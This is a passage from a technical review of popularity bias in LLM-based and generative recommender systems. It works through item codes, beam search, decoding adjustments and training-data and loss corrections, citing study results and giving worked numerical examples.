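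Both training sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference, whereas it could in the Nikkei test. But the balanced set used the 10 most frequent examples per topic rather than a random selection. The results also appear only as a chart, with no comparison between the outputs and the topics' shares of the random sample. They therefore show that uneven training data led to uneven outputs, but not whether the model exaggerated the imbalance. The test also counts each pair of topics once, even though many users share the common pairs, so users' actual exposure could be more or less even than in the test.

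Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that the model relied on general knowledge instead of memorizing the log. Their evidence is that it predicted moves in the training set much better than new ones, but a gap like that is usually a sign of memorization. In a follow-up, *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a model of this kind repeated its training data about 40% of the time. They worried that adding more examples from the logs would reinforce what the service already recommended. Repetition does less harm when the examples are balanced, since the repeated answers are then spread across topics. The later system in *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives each topic an equal share of the training examples.

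*CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Chinese search company Baidu, compares two ways of fine-tuning an AI assistant to suggest queries to users. One is ordinary fine-tuning on logged queries, and the other is fine-tuning on queries with high predicted click rates. The second method raised the click rate by 19% and the relevance score from 80.5 to 84.1, but lowered the diversity score from 85.6 to 80.1. On a creative-writing task, diversity fell from 81.4 to 75.1. Min and colleagues suggest that queries with high click rates tend to follow similar patterns.

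Baidu's diversity score measures variety within a single list of suggestions, so it can't detect popularity bias. Three varied suggestions score well even if every user gets the same three. To find default answers, Baidu would need to count how often each suggested query appears across users.

The offline tests by Hasani and colleagues at Instacart have a similar limitation. The researchers found that 97.7% of the fine-tuned model's keywords suited the user's profile, compared with 98.5% for the larger teacher model. But "milk" suits most people who buy groceries, so a model could score well by writing the same few staples for everyone. The system removes themes that are too similar to each other, but only within one user's page. In the online test, which used the teacher model rather than the fine-tuned one, Hasani and colleagues reported good coverage of niche products. They attribute this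 to a list of 300,000 possible keywords and a search step that selects suitable candidates from it. Counting the distinct keywords each model writes for the same users would show whether fine-tuning narrowed the range.

Keywords can also become repetitive because they are too broad. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to describe what people watch on a large video platform. Given a plain list of video titles, a model described one user's interest as "bengali tv shows". When the researchers first grouped the videos by topic, the model named individual series. The broad label fits many more users and videos, just as "pasta" covers 12 products in the grocery example. In their survey, repetitive labels were one of the four main causes of user dissatisfaction, but the researchers didn't measure how popular the labels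 were.

In their live test, the model also suggested new interests related to each user's existing ones. The ranking system showed videos for these new interests 41% less often than videos for existing interests, although users were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. Making the model's suggestions more varied may therefore have little effect if the ranking system continues to favour familiar interests.

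*RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) reports that a system built around language models on Taobao's homepage gave merchants more equal exposure, the opposite of what popularity bias would cause. The result covers the whole system, so it doesn't show whether the text the models write favours common interests.

### Written taste profiles

Some recommenders first summarize a user's history in words and then use the summary to choose items. If the summary leaves out a niche interest, the recommendations may leave it out too. *SPLIT*, an anonymous paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, proposes a measure of this called semantic popularity lift:

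$$\text{SPL}=\frac{E_{\text{summary}}-E_{\text{history}}}{E_{\text{history}}},\qquad E=\sum_{g}w(g)\,\theta(g)$$

Here θ(*g*) is genre *g*'s share of all users' interactions, and *w(g)* is the weight a text-similarity model gives the genre based on the summary or the history. *E* is therefore the average popularity of the genres, weighted by how closely each matches the text.

Suppose drama has 60% of all interactions, comedy 30% and film noir 10%. A user's history has weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for these genres, so its *E* is 0.24. If the summary has weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, its *E* is 0.36 and the lift is 0.5. This means the genres in the summary are on average 50% more popular than those in the user's history.

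When GPT-4o-mini summarized people's film histories, the average lift was positive for every group of users and highest for those with niche tastes. Part of the difference between groups arises because lift is measured relative to each user's starting value. A rise of 0.06 is a 50% lift for a user who starts at 0.12, but 17% for one who starts at 0.36.

The positive averages are harder to dismiss, though the measure may inflate them. Summaries name genres, while the film titles in a history only hint at them, so the similarity model may spread its weights more evenly across genres for a history than for a summary. Popular genres would then get too little weight in many histories, and even accurate summaries could have a positive lift.

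*SPLIT* also tests a correction that generates several summaries for each user and picks one with high predicted accuracy and low lift. The chosen summaries had an average lift of 0.438, compared with 0.453 to 0.462 for selection methods that did not use lift, which is only about 3% below the lowest of them. In a separate test with five candidate films, the correction ranked the right film first 40.6% of the time, compared with 35.7% for the best alternative. The small reduction in lift is unlikely to explain most of that improvement.

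In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 employees of the music service Deezer whether profiles of their musical taste were accurate. Three language models wrote the profiles, based on 15 tracks that each person played often. Each participant rated 12 profiles of their own and 5 that described other people, without knowing which were which.

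People with mainstream tastes didn't rate their profiles clearly higher or lower than others did, though a study of only 64 people could easily have missed a modest effect. People with a narrow range of tastes gave higher ratings, perhaps because 15 tracks are enough to describe what they like. Profiles with more rap got lower ratings and those with more metal got higher ones, even after Sguerra and colleagues adjusted for the listener's usual genres.

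When Sguerra and colleagues used the profiles to recommend tracks, however, users who preferred popular music got more accurate recommendations. The language models that wrote the profiles weren't fine-tuned, but the model that matched profiles to tracks was, so the difference could have arisen at either step. Even if users find their profiles accurate, the recommendations may not serve niche tastes as well as popular ones.

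Some interests were omitted because the tracks selected for the prompt didn't reflect them. One participant noticed that Brazilian funk and Afrobeat were missing, two genres they loved but seldom streamed. A language model can't describe an interest that the prompt leaves out, so an engineer should check the selected history before attributing an omission to the model.

### New items that resemble hits

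A new item has no interactions, but it can still benefit from resembling a popular one. Meehan and Pauwels (2025), in *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, studied three models that compute a vector for a new item from its text and images. The models learn to do this by imitating a conventional recommender that already favours popular items. They are generative in that they produce vectors, but they are not fine-tuned language models.

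In a test with 12,601 new electronics products, one of the models, GoRec, gave 27.6% of all places in users' top-20 lists to 50 products, about 70 times their share of the catalogue. Another 1,326 products appeared in no user's list. The most recommended products often closely resembled an existing bestseller, typically one in the top 1% by popularity. The models were in effect predicting how popular a new product would be, and they were often wrong. Some products filled tens of thousands of places although only a handful of test users had chosen them.

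GoRec's bias seems to have come mostly from the recommender it had learned to imitate, rather than from the resemblance alone. Meehan and Pauwels also tested a simple method that uses the same text and images to recommend new products similar to those a user already has, without imitating another recommender. It scored 0.43 on a measure of evenness where higher is better, compared with 0.15 for GoRec, and was slightly more accurate.

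In these models, an item with a long vector tends to get high scores from many users. Meehan and Pauwels therefore moved each vector's length closer to the average without changing its direction. For GoRec, evenness rose from 0.15 to 0.33, while ranking accuracy fell from 0.0175 to 0.0166, measured by NDCG@20, which gives more credit for hits near the top of the list.

A fine-tuned language model might make a similar mistake if a new product's title or semantic ID shared its first tokens with a bestseller's. The bigger problem for such models may be that new items hardly appear, as the toy experiments by Tu and colleagues suggest.

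## How item codes and decoding add to the bias, and how to correct them

Item codes and beam search can amplify even a slight preference for popular items left by fine-tuning. The model scores an item by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its code, so the preference can take effect several times in one code. Beam search then drops candidates that score below its cut-off. Developers can change both the codes and the decoder, in some cases without retraining the model.

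### Small advantages multiply along a code

Suppose every item has a three-token code, and at each step users' choices split 80% to 20% between a popular token and a less popular one. Now suppose the model gives the popular token odds of 5.2 to 1 at each step instead of 4 to 1, which is 1.3 times as high.

| | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Popular token, at each step | 80% | 83.9% |
| Less popular token, at each step | 20% | 16.1% |
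| Item with three popular tokens | 51.2% | 59.0% |
| Item with three less popular tokens | 0.8% | 0.42% |

An error of four percentage points per step nearly halves the tail item's probability. The odds between the two items grow by a factor of 1.3³ = 2.2, from 64:1 to 141:1.

This multiplication is part of the gradient starvation argument. Yin and colleagues state that a tail item's probability falls by at least the product of the factors, but the product is an upper bound on the fall, not a lower bound. When two tokens compete at each step, the probability can fall by a factor of at most 2.2, and it gets close to that only if the tail tokens are very rare. It falls by a factor of 1.9 in the example, and would fall by a factor of 1.5 with even splits.

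They didn't measure the factors, but a developer could by giving the model the correct earlier tokens and comparing, at each step, the average probability it assigns to popular tokens with how often those tokens are correct. If the two match at every step, popular tokens have no excess probability to multiply across steps.

Tail items usually share part of their codes with popular ones. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail*, found that 99.97% of tail items among Amazon's industrial and scientific products, and 96% among its office products, had the same first token as at least one head item. The tokens that distinguish a tail item from popular items with similar codes therefore mostly come later in the code.

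*ReSID* (Zou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the design of the codes matters. It compares two ways of making them. In the usual method, each token depends on the ones before it. The alternative, which the paper calls parallel codes, cuts the item's vector into equal pieces and encodes each separately. Both versions allowed the same number of codes. With three tokens and a beam of 20, parallel codes raised the top-200 hit rate for tail items from 8.6% to 13.0%.

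Zou and colleagues believe that popularity bias accumulates when each codebook depends on the previous one. That may be right, but the model still generates parallel codes one token at a time and multiplies their probabilities, so a repeated advantage for popular items could build up there too. Parallel codes might help simply because they describe rare items better.

### Ghost: tail items that extend a popular item's code

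Ghost, the model by Yin and colleagues, tries to limit a tail item's competition with head items to a single step. It works as follows:

1. The quantizer makes codes for the head items only.
2. Each tail item copies the full code of the head item with the most similar embedding.
3. The quantizer subtracts the vectors behind the copied tokens from the tail item's embedding and encodes the remainder as extra tokens.
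4. During fine-tuning, whenever the right answer is a tail item, a penalty pushes down the probability of a few similar head items.

The invented film from the first section has the embedding (0.9, 0.4) and the code (2, 3, 1). A less popular film at (0.95, 0.6) would normally get the code (2, 3, 2). If the first film is a head item, Ghost instead starts the less popular film's code with (2, 3, 1), whose vectors add up to (0.9, 0.4). The remainder is (0.05, 0.2), and if vector 4 in the next codebook is the closest to it, the film's full code is (2, 3, 1, 4). After generating (2, 3, 1), the model either stops and recommends the popular film or adds a 4 and recommends the less popular one.

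On musical instruments, the median number of tail items extending the same head item's code is four. The shared prefix has the combined probability of the head item and these tail items, so beam search is less likely to drop it early. But beam search can still drop it if other prefixes are more probable. To recommend a tail item to someone who wants it but has no interest in the head item, the model must still give the head item's code a high probability.

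For the penalty, Ghost finds the 200 head items most similar to the correct tail item and picks the five whose codes have the least in common with its code. Each token *c* in those five codes then adds a term to the loss:

$$-0.1\,\log\big(1-P(c)\big)$$

A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.069 to the penalty, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.011, so the penalty is largest where the model assigns the highest probability to a bestseller that is not the correct item.

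The table shows results on musical instruments. The four middle rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a system to see what each contributes. Like Ghost, these variants use codes from k-means, a clustering method.

| Model | HR@10, all | HR@10, tail | MGU@10 | ARP@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-Rec | 0.1046 | 0.0040 | 0.338 | 339 |
| LC-Rec, four-token k-means codes | 0.1116 | 0.0095 | 0.289 | 268 |
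| Same, but six tokens for tail items | 0.1080 | 0.0094 | 0.247 | 289 |
| Penalty without copied codes | 0.1102 | 0.0095 | 0.306 | 358 |
| Copied codes without penalty | 0.1003 | 0.0161 | 0.011 | 236 |
| Ghost | 0.1017 | 0.0173 | 0.096 | 210 |

Ghost's hit rate for tail items is more than four times LC-Rec's, but about 40% of the gain comes from switching to k-means codes, which isn't specific to Ghost. Another 50% comes from copying head items' codes, and the remaining 10% or so comes from the penalty. Longer codes don't help tail items without the copying.

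The penalty doesn't improve the tail hit rate on its own, but it raises it by 0.0012 when added to the copied codes. That is at most 30 of the 24,772 users, and a second training run might well reverse such a small difference. The penalty also lowers the average popularity of the recommendations but makes MGU worse, probably because tail items now get more than their share of the list. MGU can't confirm this, since it doesn't show whether they get too much or too little. For someone implementing Ghost, the codes are clearly the part to try first.

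Ghost changed exposure far more than accuracy. Tail items made up 38% of recommendations with Ghost, up from 2% with LC-Rec, in counts that add up to exactly one recommendation per user. But Ghost's overall hit rate was 9% lower than that of the LC-Rec model with the four-token k-means codes.

Zou and colleagues, who have a competing method, retested Ghost with a different, smaller model. On office products, Ghost placed 13.5% of tail targets in the top 200, compared with 4.5% for TIGER and 8.3% for OneRec's coding scheme, which also uses k-means. On industrial products, Ghost placed 16.1%, TIGER 4.6% and OneRec's scheme 14.7%, so the k-means codes again account for much of the improvement there. Ghost was also the slowest method to serve, because its tail items have longer codes.

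### Length normalization and D³

Models that write titles can have a different fault, which comes from how the decoder handles length. A title's log-probability is a sum of negative numbers, one per token, so long titles tend to score lower than short ones. Decoders for ordinary text often compensate by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. *Decoding Matters* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed why this correction causes problems for recommendations.

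Suppose one title has three tokens and a log-probability of −3, and another has six tokens and a log-probability of −3.6. The first is more likely, at 5.0% compared with 2.7%. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens gives −1 and −0.6, so the second title ranks higher.

This happens when a title contains tokens that are almost certain given the ones before them. If only one film in the catalogue starts with "Eternal Sunshine", the words "of the Spotless Mind" follow with a probability close to 1. They barely change the total, but the decoder divides it by six instead of two. Bao and colleagues call these ghost tokens, a term unrelated to the Ghost model. The problem can't arise when all codes have the same length, but it could with Ghost's codes, because dividing by length would favour the longer tail codes. Developers should therefore check whether the decoder divides by length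 before crediting Ghost's codes for a change in exposure.

D³, the decoding method in the same paper, drops the division. It also adds scores from a helper model, a conventional recommender that sees only item numbers and no text. At each step, the helper's score for a token is the log of the probability it gives to items that continue with that token, as a share of the items still possible. D³ then takes a weighted average of the two models' running scores:

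$$\tilde S=\alpha\,S_{\text{language model}}+(1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{helper}}$$

In the earlier example with four films, the language model gave "Back" 0.40, "Blade" 0.35 and "Alien" 0.25, and a beam of two dropped *Alien*. Suppose the helper gives *Alien* 0.50, *Blade Runner* 0.30 and the two "Back" films a total of 0.20. With equal weights, the combined score is the square root of the two probabilities' product. This gives "Alien" 0.35, "Blade" 0.32 and "Back" 0.28, so the beam now keeps *Alien*.

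D³ was designed to raise accuracy and stop lists from filling up with near-duplicates such as PlayStation 3 and PlayStation 4. Neither of its changes targets popularity. In the log-probability example, dropping the division promotes the three-token title, which may well be the bestseller. Ranking items by their true probability also keeps any popularity bias in those probabilities.

Gao and colleagues compared standard decoding of a fine-tuned BIGRec model with D³ and with a higher temperature:

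| Data | Decoding | HR@5 | DGU@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDs | Standard | 0.0715 | 0.217 |
| CDs | D³ | 0.0999 | 0.355 |
| CDs | Higher temperature | 0.0627 | 0.222 |
| Video games | Standard | 0.0466 | 0.151 |
| Video games | D³ | 0.0607 | 0.220 |
| Video games | Higher temperature | 0.0444 | 0.129 |
| Films | Standard | 0.1134 | 0.123 |
| Films | D³ | 0.1225 | 0.147 |
| Films | Higher temperature | 0.1061 | 0.139 |

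On every dataset, D³ was more accurate than standard decoding but moved exposure further from the data. Its DGU was the worst in the comparison on both games and CDs. The helper model, SASRec, had a DGU of only 0.184 on CDs, so the combination was more biased there than either model alone. Perhaps popular CDs are the ones that both models rate fairly highly, so adding the scores favors them. Because D³ makes two changes at once, these results don't show how much of the effect came from the change related to length.

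### Where beam search loses tail items

*Alien* dropped out of the beam because two titles shared the opening "Back". Huang and colleagues show that this problem is general, because a partial code's score is the total probability of everything that could follow it. An item with a probability of 3% that shares its opening with no other item can therefore lose to a group of ten items with 1% each. Fine-tuned models give tail items little probability, so groups made up mostly of tail items tend to drop out first.

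Zou and colleagues measured how often beam search drops the correct item when it keeps 20 partial codes at each step and a complete code has six tokens. After two tokens, the search had dropped 62.5% of the tail items that users chose next. After all six, it had dropped 90.2% of them, compared with 58.7% of the head items that users chose next.

*History-Conditioned Joint-Prefix Alignment for Generative Recommendation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for head and tail items together. On three datasets, between 91.9% and 96.6% of the correct items missing from the top ten had dropped out of the beam in the first two steps. On beauty products, 43.6% of the correct items were still in the beam after the first token, 14.3% after the second and 10.1% after the whole code, and 6.7% reached the top ten.

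*APAO* (2026) attributes such losses to a mismatch between training and use. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, so the loss doesn't account for the decoder permanently dropping a code whose opening tokens score low. The paper proposes extra training objectives for the opening tokens of codes.

### Whether the search or the model is at fault

An item can leave the beam early just because the model gives it a low probability, so these figures alone don't show that beam search is the main cause. To separate the effect of the search from that of the model's scores, *Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items* (Yao and Zhu, 2026) used TIGER models to score every item in the catalogue, then compared each model's true top ten with the ten items that beam search returned.

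Beam search with a width of 50 kept between 88% and 99% of the true top ten. It dropped all the missing items at the first step, so Yao and Zhu widened the beam there. They kept 100, then 30, then 20 partial codes over the first three steps instead of 50 at each, which needs the same number of expansions. This kept at least 98% of the true top ten in all six of their settings.

A more accurate search hardly changed how often the list contained the user's next item. On sports products, the share of the model's own top ten that the search found rose from 88% to 99%, but the number of users whose next item was in the list rose only from 659 to 677, out of 35,598. Most of the missing items were not in the model's own top ten, so even a perfect search would have missed them.

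Yao and Zhu don't separate head and tail items, so beam search could still hurt tail items more than head items. Huang and colleagues tested something close to this. For each user, they took 25 tail items that had often occurred alongside the user's past items, and had the model score them directly so that the beam couldn't drop them. This added between 98 and 159 correct tail items to the candidates in each of four settings. The model ranked at most nine of these in the top ten in any setting, and none in two of the settings.

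Widening the beam from 50 to 75 partial codes brought in 66 more correct tail items on industrial products and 63 more on office products, but the number in the top ten fell by one on industrial products and rose by one on office products.

So the early losses mostly reflect low scores from the model, and the beam adds a smaller error. An engineer can check this by scoring the whole catalogue for a sample of users. If the top ten from full scoring contains as many head items as the beam's top ten, better search won't reduce the popularity bias.

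### Discounting popular openings

A decoder can adjust the scores if they are the problem. PATH, the method of Sun and colleagues, changes the training and then adjusts the scores during decoding. For training, it counts how often one two-token opening of an item code follows another in the training data. From these counts, it predicts which openings will follow the user's last five items, giving more weight to recent ones. It then trains the model to match this prediction in addition to the usual target.

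When the model has finished its list, PATH compares how likely an opening is for this user, *q*, with how common it is overall, *P*:

$$\text{score}=\log \pi_\theta(\text{item})+0.02\,\log\frac{q}{P}$$

An opening gets a bonus of 0.022 if it is three times as likely for this user as for users overall, and no bonus if it is equally likely for both, however popular it is. Sun and colleagues cap the logarithm at 3 in either direction, so the adjustment can change an item's probability by about 6% at most. It also can't restore items that beam search has already dropped.

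Most of the gain came from the training, which raised the top-ten hit rate on beauty products from 0.0671 to 0.0844. Adding the discount raised it only slightly more, to 0.0856. Training on the first token alone helped more correct items survive the first step, but the share that survived the whole code barely changed, at 10.1%. Training on both tokens raised that share to 11.8%. Giving each user a prediction made from someone else's history lowered it to 9.4%, so the personal part of the prediction matters.

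Whether PATH reduces popularity bias is unknown, because Sun and colleagues report no exposure measures or separate results for tail items. The training could increase the bias, since popular openings follow nearly everything and so appear in most of the predictions.

ReSID, Zou and colleagues' system, applies its discount during the search, when it can still keep the opening tokens of an item's code from being dropped. At each step, it divides a token's probability by the square root of the token's frequency in the training data after the same opening, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. If two tokens have frequencies of 80% and 20% and the model gives them probabilities of 85% and 15%, the discounted probabilities are 74% and 26%.

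A discount alone would also promote rare items that don't suit the user. ReSID therefore favours openings whose items resemble a vector of the user's interests. It also accepts partial matches, so a generated code retrieves any item whose code differs from it in at most three of the six tokens. The table shows how removing each part changes the hit rate for tail items on office products.

| Version | Tail targets in top 50 | Tail targets in top 200 |
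|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| No popularity discount | 6.5% | 18.8% |
| No user-interest score | 7.5% | 19.3% |
| No partial matches | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Codes that depend on earlier tokens | 7.7% | 17.0% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that partial matching is the main source of the gains. For the top 200, this is largely because a beam of 20 yields only 20 codes, which can't fill 200 places without partial matches. For the top 50, removing the discount hurts most, although the difference is only about 23 of about 1,400 test cases.

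When a tail item's last usable opening left the beam, between 84% and 95% of the irrelevant openings that stayed in were more common in the training data than the tail opening. A moderate popularity discount at that one step let the tail opening overtake only 1% to 4% of them.

ReSID's gains were smaller in live use than offline. In offline tests on the company's own data, it found almost four times as many tail targets as TIGER. In a 12-day live test on the company's advertising platform in July 2026, replacing a TIGER-style system with ReSID increased the tail's share of exposure by 4.0% and advertising revenue by 1.3%. The other sources of candidates and the ranking model stayed the same, which probably reduced the effect.

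### Adding tail items outside the beam

Adjusting the scores of first tokens has limited effect because nearly every tail item shares its first token with a head item, so a bonus for that token helps both. Huang and colleagues' method, CAPE, therefore works with complete items. It adds 25 tail items to the candidate list, choosing those that most often occurred with the user's past items, and gives tail candidates a bonus based on these co-occurrences. CAPE never changes the model's first recommendation and needs no retraining.

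The table shows top-ten hit rates for tail items. The model is MiniOneRec, a fine-tuned language model with 1.5 billion parameters that generates three-token item codes.

| Version | Industrial products | LastFM music |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search alone | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Extra candidates, no bonus | 3.7% | 8.7% |
| Bonus, no extra candidates | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.2% |

On industrial products, correct tail items in the beam scored too low, and the bonus produced nearly all of the improvement. On music, the model already ranked almost every correct tail item in its beam among the top ten, so the bonus could help little until CAPE supplied more candidates. The right correction for a catalogue therefore depends on how many correct tail items reach the beam and how many of those reach the top ten.

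Subtracting a popularity term from the scores of the same candidates left the hit rate on industrial products at 3.7%. Demoting popular items moves tail items up the ranking but doesn't identify which of them the user wants.

CAPE's overall hit rate stayed about the same on industrial products (12.5%, compared with 12.6%) and rose from 7.5% to 12.1% on music. When Huang and colleagues gave the bonus to head items as well, the overall rate on industrial products rose to 13.5% and the tail rate fell to 4.4%, so restricting the bonus to tail items lowers overall accuracy somewhat. CAPE also can't help new items, which haven't occurred alongside other items yet. Unlike re-ranking by popularity group, it has no target for the tail's share of the list, so developers should check whether tail items get too much exposure.

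### What temperature can do

Raising the temperature requires no new codes, counts or training, but its effect depends on how the decoder picks tokens. It doesn't change greedy decoding, because the most likely token stays the same. When the decoder samples at random, a higher temperature reliably moves exposure from the items the model favours to the rest, and results vary more between users and between repeat visits.

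With beam search, the effect of temperature has little to do with popularity. Suppose the first token is P with probability 0.60 or Q with probability 0.40. P leads to two items, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and Q leads to only one. The overall probabilities are then 0.42 and 0.18 for the items under P and 0.40 for the item under Q. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.33, 0.22 and 0.45, so the item under Q ranks first. It gains because its code has only one uncertain step, and it would gain just as much if it were the bestseller.

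Raising the temperature had inconsistent effects in tests by Gao and colleagues. It improved DGU on games but worsened it on CDs and films, and MGU improved by no more than 0.003 on any of the three. Accuracy fell on all three. Bao and colleagues also found that a higher temperature reduced accuracy on CDs, lowering HR@10 from 0.0956 to 0.0879.

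## Correcting the training data and the loss

When the model scores tail items too low, a better decoder can do little to help, so developers have to change what the model learns. They can edit the training examples, change how much each example or token counts, or add a new term to the loss. The simplest edit is to remove repeated targets, which gave the Nikkei model a wider range of headlines but discarded about 99% of its training data. The methods below are ordered from the smallest change to the training process to the largest, except for the last two, which work on an already trained model.

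### Replacing popular items with similar niche ones

Yin and colleagues tested a method that keeps every user's record but replaces some of the head items in it with the most similar tail item. For example, someone who bought a bestselling guitar tuner might appear in the edited data as the buyer of an obscure one. The method needs only popularity counts and a measure of item similarity. One version, Augmentation, trains on the original and edited sequences together, while the other, Substitution, trains on the edited sequences alone.

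They chose the replacement probability *p* to make head and tail items equally common, assuming that head items start with 80% of the interactions:

$$0.8-0.8p=0.2+0.8p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.375$$

Substitution then trains on a 50:50 split. Augmentation mixes this with the original 80:20 split, which gives 65:35.

The edit probably went further than that on the musical instruments data. Head items made up only about 64% of the histories there, by the earlier estimate, so replacing 37.5% of those items leaves the head with about 40% of the edited data.

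The table shows the results on musical instruments, along with those of IFairLRS, the next method.

| Model | HR@10, all | HR@10, tail | MGU@10 | ARP@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-Rec | 0.1046 | 0.0040 | 0.338 | 339 |
| Augmentation | 0.1039 | 0.0105 | 0.205 | 243 |
| Substitution | 0.0914 | 0.0084 | 0.011 | 230 |
| IFairLRS, weights only | 0.1072 | 0.0081 | 0.323 | 300 |
| IFairLRS, weights and re-ranking | 0.1053 | 0.0110 | 0.233 | 287 |

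Substitution's MGU is almost perfect, but the model still exaggerated popularity. If the reference is the original histories, about 64% of the model's recommendations were head items, although only about 40% of its training data were. The edit happened to cancel out the exaggeration. The same *p* could easily overshoot or undershoot on another catalogue, so it needs tuning against the model's actual recommendations.

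The edited examples also record choices that no user made. Substitution's overall hit rate was 13% below LC-Rec's, and although it showed more tail items than Augmentation, it found fewer of the ones users wanted. Augmentation keeps the real choices. Its overall hit rate was less than 1% below LC-Rec's on instruments, 7% below on art supplies and 12% below on video games, where Substitution's was 27% below. Augmentation also doubles the number of training sequences, so each pass takes about twice as long.

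### Weighting groups of items: IFairLRS

IFairLRS, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2024 along with their group-share metrics, reweights the training examples without altering them. It compares each item group's share of the training targets with its share of users' histories, then sets the weights to reduce the difference. For example, if head items make up 65% of the histories but 75% of the targets, weighting head targets by 0.65/0.75 ≈ 0.87 and tail targets by 0.35/0.25 = 1.4 restores the 65:35 split.

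A perfectly trained model would then learn that split, according to the weighting formula given earlier. But if the targets already match the histories, all the weights are close to 1 and training hardly changes. The weights also can't stop a service from showing everyone the most probable item, so the excess caused by ranking remains.

IFairLRS has an optional second part that re-ranks the finished list. It adjusts each item's score according to its group's excess exposure. Suppose the head's share of recommendations is 0.25 too high, the tail's is 0.25 too low, and the penalty is 0.4 times the gap. A head item with a score of 0.80 drops to 0.70, and a tail item with 0.65 rises to 0.75 and overtakes it. Every user gets the same adjustment, including those who mostly like bestsellers.

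On musical instruments, the weights alone doubled the tail hit rate but barely changed MGU. Re-ranking helped more, especially near the top of the list, with an MGU of 0.158 for the top five items and 0.233 for the top ten. The re-ranker may have had only a few tail candidates and used them all in the first few positions.

The weights do not always help, however. On art supplies, the tail hit rate with weights was 0.0191, below LC-Rec's 0.0269. In the tests with different model sizes, weighting improved the overall hit rate, the tail hit rate, MGU and ARP of the top ten for the three smaller models, but made all four slightly worse for the largest. When Gao and colleagues tested the weights on a model that writes titles, DGU stayed the same on CDs, improved slightly on games and got worse on films.

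*Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results with BIGRec. On MovieLens, the weights raised the tail's share of the top five from 33% to 45% but lowered the hit rate (HR@5) from 0.0220 to 0.0180. Adding re-ranking raised the share to 50% and lowered the hit rate to 0.0084. On Amazon video games, the weights lowered both the hit rate, from 0.0304 to 0.0135, and the tail's share, from 42% to 35%.

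The fall in the tail's share may be consistent with IFairLRS's goal of matching the share in users' histories, because BIGRec's matching step can give unpopular games too much exposure, as it did on Steam. The loss of accuracy is harder to justify. Weighting is still easy to try for someone who already plans to fine-tune, but each setting needs a full training run, and the results so far give little basis for predicting whether it will help.

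### Weighting the tokens of an item code

Chiu and colleagues give different weights to the tokens within a semantic ID, which ordinary fine-tuning weights equally. The early tokens eliminate most of the candidate items. In a catalogue of musical instruments, the first token rules out 99.6% of the items, and the second rules out 88% of the rest.

Their first set of weights favours the tokens that narrow the choice most. For each prefix length *k*, they group the items whose codes share the first *k* tokens and compute μ_k, the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. Token *k*'s weight is proportional to the drop from μ_{k−1} to μ_k. For example, if μ_0 to μ_4 are 10, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 for a four-token code, the drops are 6, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the weights, scaled to add up to 4, are 2.53, 0.84, 0.42 and 0.21.

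The second set favours rare tokens. The weight of a token that appears *n* times is proportional to 1/*E_n*, where

$$E_n=\frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}$$

The idea is that each repetition of a token adds less information than the one before. With β = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, *E_n* is 1 for a token that appears once, 9.6 for ten appearances, 63 for a hundred, and about 100 for a thousand or more. The musical instruments data have about 512,000 interactions and 1,024 possible tokens, and the average token appears about 2,000 times. Many of the tokens therefore have about the same *E_n*, and the formula boosts only the rarest.

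These weights also add up to 4 for every code, so a tail item gets no more total weight than a bestseller. If an item's tokens appear 5,000, 2,000, 300 and 20 times, their weights are 0.47, 0.47, 0.49 and 2.57. Suppose this item shares its first three tokens with a more popular one whose tokens all have a weight of 1, and users choose the popular one 80% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the rare final token a probability of 39% instead of 20%. But the item counts less than half as much in training the opening tokens, where beam search drops most tail items. A rare item whose four tokens are all common in other codes gets no boost.

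Training combines three losses, one with each set of weights and one without any:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha_{\text{front}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{front}}+\alpha_{\text{rare}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rare}}+\alpha_{\text{plain}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}}$$

The shares α add up to 1. The rare-token loss's share starts at zero and grows on a schedule, so the model learns broad categories before rare details. Learned parameters also adjust the shares. In one run on Yelp data, the rare-token loss became the largest part after about 14,000 steps.

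The method raised TIGER's HR@10 by an average of 3.4% across four datasets. HR@10 rose from 0.0501 to 0.0512 on musical instruments and from 0.0391 to 0.0419 on Yelp. Most of the gain on musical instruments came from how the losses are combined. With both sets of weights on a simple fixed schedule, HR@10 was 0.0500, no better than without them. The method also improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and it adds almost no computation to training because developers can compute the weights once beforehand.

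Chiu and colleagues report larger accuracy gains for tail items (the less popular half of the catalogue) than for head items. They had shown that ordinary TIGER recommends popular items too often, but they didn't repeat that comparison for the corrected model. The tail gains are a good sign, but head items could still get almost the same share of exposure as before.

### Flower: matching a target distribution

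Flower, Gao and colleagues' method, adds a term to the loss that guides how the model divides its probability among all the valid next tokens. It is based on generative flow networks, which learn to produce each outcome in proportion to a reward. For example, a flow network with rewards of 6, 3 and 1 for three titles should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes reward instead, which can lead a model to repeat a single answer.

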